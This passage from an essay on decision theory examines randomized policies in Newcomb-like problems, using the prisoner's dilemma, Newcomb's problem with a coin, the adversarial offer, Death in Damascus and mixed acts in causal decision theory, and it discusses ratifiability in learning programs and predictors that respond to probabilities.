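A learning program can also weigh one act at a time, without reasoning about where it is. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study such programs in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). The programs estimate the reward for each action, update the estimates from experience, and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. The reward depends on the program's policy as well as its act. One example is a self-driving car that always drives carefully. Other drivers learn this and cut in front of it more often, although no single careful manoeuvre causes them to.

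They prove that if the program's estimates become accurate and it eventually takes the action that looks best almost every time, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one under which every action it keeps using has the highest expected reward. "Ratifiable" has a narrower meaning here than it has for the driver, because the program never considers that an act might be its copy's. It compares the rewards for its own acts while holding fixed the policy that everyone else responds to. Against an exact twin in the original prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns $1,000 more at any given p, so if the program settles, it must settle on defecting.

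The programs can also get stuck as the driver did. In a coordination game, each player gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. If the opponent draws from the same policy as the program, three policies are ratifiable: always a (worth 2), always b (worth 1), and a with probability 1/3 (worth 2/3). We can therefore infer little about how good a policy is from the fact that it is ratifiable.

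In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the program gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss, and its opponent chooses each action with the same probability as the program does. The best policy is to play the same action every time, because every round is then a draw. But a program that always plays rock finds that paper would win, so it switches. The only ratifiable policy is to play each action a third of the time, which loses 3 per round on average.

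An agent who used Generalised Thirding could stay with rock. She would reason that if she switches to paper, the real player gains 1 if she is that player and loses 10 if she is the opponent, for an average loss of 4.5. The programs do not make this calculation, and Bell and colleagues suspect that they never settle in this game. In their simulations, one type of program kept switching actions, staying with each for longer and longer.

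When the environment responds to the policy without sudden jumps, at least one ratifiable policy exists. But Bell and colleagues prove that a program learning from experience may be unable to reach one. They construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to take each action a third of the time. Whenever the program gets close to that mixture, what it learns moves it away again, and with probability 1 it never settles on any policy.

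An agent that weighs one act at a time has better prospects in a version of the story of Death where the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. A program that chose at random but favored actions that had earned high rewards reliably found this policy, as long as it reduced its randomness slowly enough. A program that almost always took the action that looked best couldn't settle on this policy, because it had no way to choose one city twice as often as the other.

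## What changes when a predictor responds to the randomizing itself?

In the problems that Bell and colleagues study, rewards depend on a program's probabilities as well as its acts. An agent who chooses whole policies needs to know how a predictor uses her policy's probabilities, because it can use them in several ways, and the best policy may be different for each.

### Newcomb's problem with a coin

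Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent takes only the opaque box with probability q, and both boxes otherwise. She gets the contents of the opaque box either way, and gets the extra $1,000 when she takes both. Her policy is therefore worth

$1,000,000 × (chance that the opaque box is full) + $1,000(1 − q).

One predictor might simulate the agent once, with an independent random draw, and fill the box if the simulated agent takes only that box. Another might calculate q and fill the box if it is above one half. A third might leave the box empty for anyone who randomizes. Robert Nozick, who introduced the problem to philosophers in 1969, stipulated the third kind.

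| When the predictor fills the box | Value of the policy | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| One simulated draw takes one box | $1,000 + $999,000q | q = 1, worth $1,000,000 |
| q is above 1/2 | $1,001,000 − $1,000q above 1/2, otherwise $1,000 − $1,000q | None, though values approach $1,000,500 |
| q is exactly 1 | $1,000,000 at q = 1, otherwise $1,000 − $1,000q | q = 1, worth $1,000,000 |

Against the predictor who simulates one draw, the formula is the same as in the original twin dilemma, and any randomizing loses money.

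Against the predictor with a threshold, an agent who sets q to 0.6 is sure to find the box full and collects the extra $1,000 four times in ten, so she expects $1,000,400. Lowering q to 0.51 raises this to $1,000,490, and lowering it to 0.501 raises it to $1,000,499. But at exactly one half the box is empty and she expects $500. For any q above one half, a slightly lower q that is still above one half does better, so no policy is best. An agent who randomizes with strings of a fixed length doesn't have this problem, because she has only finitely many probabilities to choose from. With ten-bit strings, she should take one box on 513 of the 1,024 strings, for an expected $1,000,499.02.

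An agent who takes one box 99.9% of the time expects only $1 against Nozick's predictor. This is an exception to Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that nondeterminism weakens the connection between prediction and action without removing it. If the predictor counts occasional slips as randomizing, it leaves the box empty both for an agent who slips once in a thousand times and for one who slips half the time.

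Predictors who take many samples fall between these cases. If a predictor simulates the agent 101 times and predicts the majority choice, the best q is about 0.70, with an expected payoff of about $1,000,287. If she simulates the agent 100 times and fills the box only when every simulation takes one box, the best q is 1, and lowering it to 0.99 reduces the expected payoff to about $366,000.

### Is it fair to reward or punish a distribution?

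Causal decision theorists often say that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some problems are unfair in this way, such as one where a mind reader gives $1,000,000 only to followers of EDT. Informally, they call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They believe FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem, although they admit nobody has defined fairness precisely. Newcomb's problem is fair by their standard because the predictor responds only to her forecast of how many boxes the agent will take, not to the agent's reasons.

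An agent's probabilities may not count as her behaviour. Suppose two people each take one box, but the first was certain to do so and the second had a 10% chance of taking both. Nozick's predictor gives the first $1,000,000 and the second nothing. They did the same thing, so one could argue that the predictor is punishing the second for how she decided. This argument is strongest against FDT in its published form, where the decision function outputs a single act and a coin flip seems to be part of the procedure for choosing it.

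But Yudkowsky and Soares also defend FDT's advice in Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. So she responds to what the agent would do after an observation the agent may never make. The result of a coin toss is also an observation, and q summarizes what the agent would do after each possible result. If Drescher's predictor is fair, a predictor who responds to q seems fair too. The agent can choose q, and the predictor treats any two agents with the same q alike, whichever theory they follow.

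A predictor who left the box empty for anyone who looked at a coin would be unfair by this standard. An agent could look at the coin and take one box whichever way it landed. Her q would be 1, so the predictor would be punishing her for a step in her reasoning that doesn't affect what she does.

If the predictor with a threshold is fair, Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about FDT needs a small qualification. Whatever q an FDT agent picks, an agent with a q slightly closer to one half has a higher expected payoff. The FDT agent can make this shortfall as small as she likes, but she can't match every rival, and no other theory would let her do so.

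Randomizing also affects their example of why fairness is hard to define. Someone has a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The claim that Fiona always loses, while followers of other theories might win, assumes that Fiona and her copy can't make independent draws. If there are two possible acts and each of them tosses her own fair coin to choose, Fiona escapes punishment half the time. So does everyone else, whatever they do, because the copy is equally likely to choose either act.

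### The adversarial offer

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who one-boxes with probability q gets the same average payoff whether the predictor foresees the agent's actual draw or simulates a separate one. In both cases the opaque box is full with probability q, and the payoffs from the two boxes add up. The difference between the predictors matters when the agent does better by not matching the prediction.

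Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the "adversarial offer", a problem from a 2021 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer. An agent can buy one of two boxes for $1 or refuse both. A predictor has already simulated her and put $3 in the box that the simulated copy did not buy. If the copy refused both, the predictor put the $3 in a box at random.

Suppose the agent and the copy draw independently. If the agent buys with probability s and is equally likely to pick either box, the $3 is equally likely to be in either. A box costs $1 and returns $1.50 on average, so her policy is worth $0.50 × s. She should always buy and toss a fair coin to choose the box, for an expected gain of $0.50. If she always buys but favours one box by 70 to 30, she finds the $3 only 42% of the time and her expected gain falls to $0.26. If she always buys box 1, she loses $1 every time.

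If the agent and her copy share a random draw, the copy took whichever box she now takes, so any box she buys is empty. Buying with probability s then has an expected value of −$1 × s, so she should refuse to buy.

An agent who compares whole policies gets both answers right. Cooper and colleagues' method is for a causal reasoner who weighs one act at a time and thinks she may be the simulation. If the draws are independent, she has no reason to depart from the even mixture. If she is real, either box is worth $0.50 to her and refusing is worth nothing. If she is the simulation, her choice doesn't change the real agent's expected $0.50.

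With a shared draw, she can't settle on refusing. Suppose she expects to refuse. If she is the simulation, her act makes no difference, because the real agent will refuse anyway. If she is real, the copy has refused, so the $3 is equally likely to be in either box and buying one looks worth $0.50. She will therefore want to buy if she gives any credence to being real.

Giving her a different expectation about what she will do doesn't help. Whatever chances she assigns to the copy's acts, the box that the copy is less likely to take contains the $3 with probability at least one half. Buying that box therefore appears to gain the real agent at least $0.50, but if she buys it, the shared draw guarantees that it is empty. Cooper and colleagues conclude that their method needs independent randomization. The method fails with a shared draw because a causal reasoner holds the copy's act fixed while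 she varies her own, even though the two acts never differ. No belief about whether she is the real agent or the copy can correct this.

In another version, the predictor penalizes mixing. She simulates the agent four times and leaves both boxes empty unless all four copies do the same thing, in which case she follows the earlier rule. The best policy is to buy a box a little less than 5% of the time. All four copies then refuse about 83% of the time, so one of the boxes usually still contains $3, and the agent gains about a cent on average. Randomizing this little is profitable because four samples often fail to reveal a small probability of buying. If the predictor could instead read the agent's probabilities, and left both boxes empty whenever the agent mixed, the agent would have nothing to gain by buying and should always refuse.

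### When the predictor's response jumps

Cooper and colleagues' method can also fail with independent draws if the predictor's behaviour changes suddenly as the agent's probabilities change. They imagine an agent with a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor poisoned the wine if she foresaw any chance, however small, that the agent would drink it. Drinking safe wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine is worth −100, and not drinking is worth 0.

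If the agent drinks with any probability p above zero, the wine is certain to be poisoned and her policy is worth −100p. The best policy is never to drink. But if she expects to follow it, she can be sure the wine is safe, so drinking looks like a gain of 1. Thinking that she may be part of the predictor's forecast doesn't stop her, because the real agent won't drink whether or not the wine is poisoned. So the best policy isn't ratifiable.

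The argument that the best policy is ratifiable relies on small shifts having almost no joint effect, which is true for the absent-minded driver but not here. If the agent with the wine raises p from 0 to 0.01, the change in her own act alone raises her expected utility by 0.01, but the predictor goes from certainly not poisoning the wine to certainly poisoning it. The joint effect of the two changes lowers her expected utility by 1.01, since she drinks one time in a hundred and each drink is now worth 101 less. This is 101 times as large as the effect of her act alone, and the ratio stays the same for smaller shifts.

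Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs solves this problem. By their definition, a theory is reasonable only if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of her that might exist, treats that copy's act as her own, and gives no credence to situations that are certain not to arise. To leave the wine alone for causal reasons, she would have to suspect that she is facing poisoned wine even though her own policy rules that out, which violates the last condition.

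A predictor who relied on simulations would not cause this difficulty. If she simulated the agent 100 times and poisoned the wine when any simulation drank it, the best policy would be to drink with a probability of about 1 in 20,000. More simulations would lower the best probability, but it would reach zero only for a predictor who could distinguish even a tiny probability from zero.

An agent who weighs one act at a time also does badly in Newcomb's problem when the predictor uses a threshold. Suppose she expects to take one box with probability q = 0.6. The opaque box is full, and it would still be full if q were slightly lower, so taking both boxes seems to gain her $1,000 and she lowers q. The same reasoning applies at every value above one half. Once q reaches one half, the box is empty, but she still has a reason to take both. She ends up at q = 0 with $1,000. Cooper and colleagues'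 more general rule for assigning credences doesn't prevent this, because it uses the slope of the predictor's response, which is zero everywhere except at the jump.

### Death and the random coin

The difference between foreseeing a policy and foreseeing the result of a random draw matters most in Death in Damascus. In Soares and Levinstein's version, Death tells a man in Damascus that it is coming for him tomorrow. Death is a perfect predictor and has already chosen which city to look in. The man values his life at $1,000 and can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. If he follows FDT, he reasons that Death's choice depends on the output of his decision function, so he will die in either city, and he stays to save the dollar.

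Soares and Levinstein then discuss a case devised by Arif Ahmed. Fleeing is now free, but someone offers to sell the man a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether he will buy it, but can only guess how it will land. Without the coin he is certain to die, but with it he has an even chance of surviving, worth $500, or $499 after paying for the coin. They think he should clearly buy it. FDT also recommends buying it, because buying is one of the outputs he can compare and the only one that gives him any chance of escape.

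Under the versions of CDT that they consider, the agent should not buy the coin. A causal reasoner treats Death's location as unaffected by his own choice. He must think that at least one of the two cities is at least 50% likely to be safe, so he values going there at $500 or more. He values buying the coin at only $499, so he turns it down, even though he knows that Death will find him without it.

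If Death can also foresee how the coin will land, buying it is worth −$1. Soares and Levinstein call a coin "pseudo-random" if Death can predict it but the man can't. Such a coin doesn't protect him, just as a random number doesn't help two copies act differently if both receive the same one. If Death foresees the toss with probability f and otherwise has to guess, the coin is worth $500(1 − f) − $1, so the man should buy it unless f is above 99.8%.

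In FDT, the output of the man's decision function determines whether he tosses the coin, and therefore what Death foresees about his policy. Whether Death also knows the result depends on Death and the coin, not on FDT, and the man has to include this in his model of the problem.

### Mixed acts in causal decision theory

Some causal decision theorists have used randomizing to address the Death in Damascus problem. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, treats the story as a game in which meeting Death is worth −100 and escaping is worth 0. Harper assumes Death can foresee which mixture the man chooses but not which city comes up. If the man chooses each city with probability one half, he expects −50 wherever Death goes. If he chooses Damascus with probability 0.6, he should assume Death will go there, and he expects −60.

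In a second version, staying in Damascus lets the man visit his mother, which is worth 5 whether or not he dies. The even mixture is still best, and guarantees him −47.5. It is ratifiable only if he thinks Death will be in Damascus with probability 0.525, the probability at which the two cities look equally good to him.

Harper concludes that an agent should choose only ratifiable options, and that a mixture is often ratifiable when no definite act is. In his view, the man doesn't need to buy a coin, because whenever he leans towards one city, his own reasoning pushes him back towards the other, until he is effectively a chance device himself. Harper assumes that Death can't predict the outcome of this process any better than a real coin toss, whereas Soares and Levinstein assume that Death can predict it. If Harper is right about the man's mind, he has an even chance of survival without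 a coin, so it would be sensible to turn down one that costs $1.

Frank Arntzenius made a similar proposal in 2008, based on the principle that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting a decision. The agent adjusts her expectations about what she will do until no act looks better than the current mixture, then chooses that mixture. Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that this goes wrong when the predictor can foresee which act the mixture will produce.

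Plommer explains the mistake with a bet. A woman has adopted two brothers, Tom and Tim, and doesn't yet know whether they are cats or dogs. Both are equally likely, so an even bet on Tim's species is fair. But a friend proposes that she bet that Tim is a dog if Tom turns out to be a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom turns out to be a dog. Each bet is fair by itself, yet she is certain to lose, because Tom's species determines both which bet she makes and which bet wins.

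A mixed act can have the same defect. On a game show, an agent may open box A or box B, and gets an extra $10 if she opens A. The host has put $100 in whichever box he foresaw she would not open. By Arntzenius's method, she should open A with probability 11/20, since she then thinks the $100 is in A with probability 9/20 and values each box at $55. By this method, the mixture is also worth $55, the average of the two. But the host has foreseen which box she will actually open, so she will never get the $100. She gets only the $10 when she opens A, which averages $5.50.

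Once she has settled on the mixture, a causal reasoner would therefore prefer to open either box for certain, since that still looks worth $55. Plommer shows that the same is true of every mixture in this game and that neither definite act is ratifiable, so no option is. The causal theorist must then either drop the ratifiability requirement or accept that it sometimes rules out every option. An agent who compares whole policies values opening A with probability p at $10p, so she opens A for certain and gets $10.

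Plommer thinks Death must be a predictor of this kind, because the point of the story is that nobody can cheat Death, and a man who could toss an unforeseeable coin would always have an even chance of escaping. This is a reasonable reading, but it doesn't show that Harper miscalculated. Harper stated the opposite assumption and correctly computed the value of the mixture under it.

Plommer accepts that mixed acts can be ratifiable if the host foresees only the agent's probabilities. In that version of the game show, the host puts the $100 in box B if p is above 11/20 and in box A if p is below it. At exactly 11/20, he puts it in A with probability 9/20 and in B otherwise. Both boxes are then worth $55, so the agent has no reason to change her mind.

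But she can get more than $55. If she opens A with probability 0.54, the $100 is certain to be in A, and her policy is worth 0.54 × $110, or $59.40. By raising the probability toward 11/20, she can get as close as she likes to $60.50, but she can't reach it, just as she can't reach $1,000,500 against the predictor with a threshold. A causal reasoner couldn't stay with 0.54, because she would know that the $100 was in A and would want to open A every time. If that were her policy, though, the host would have put the money in B.
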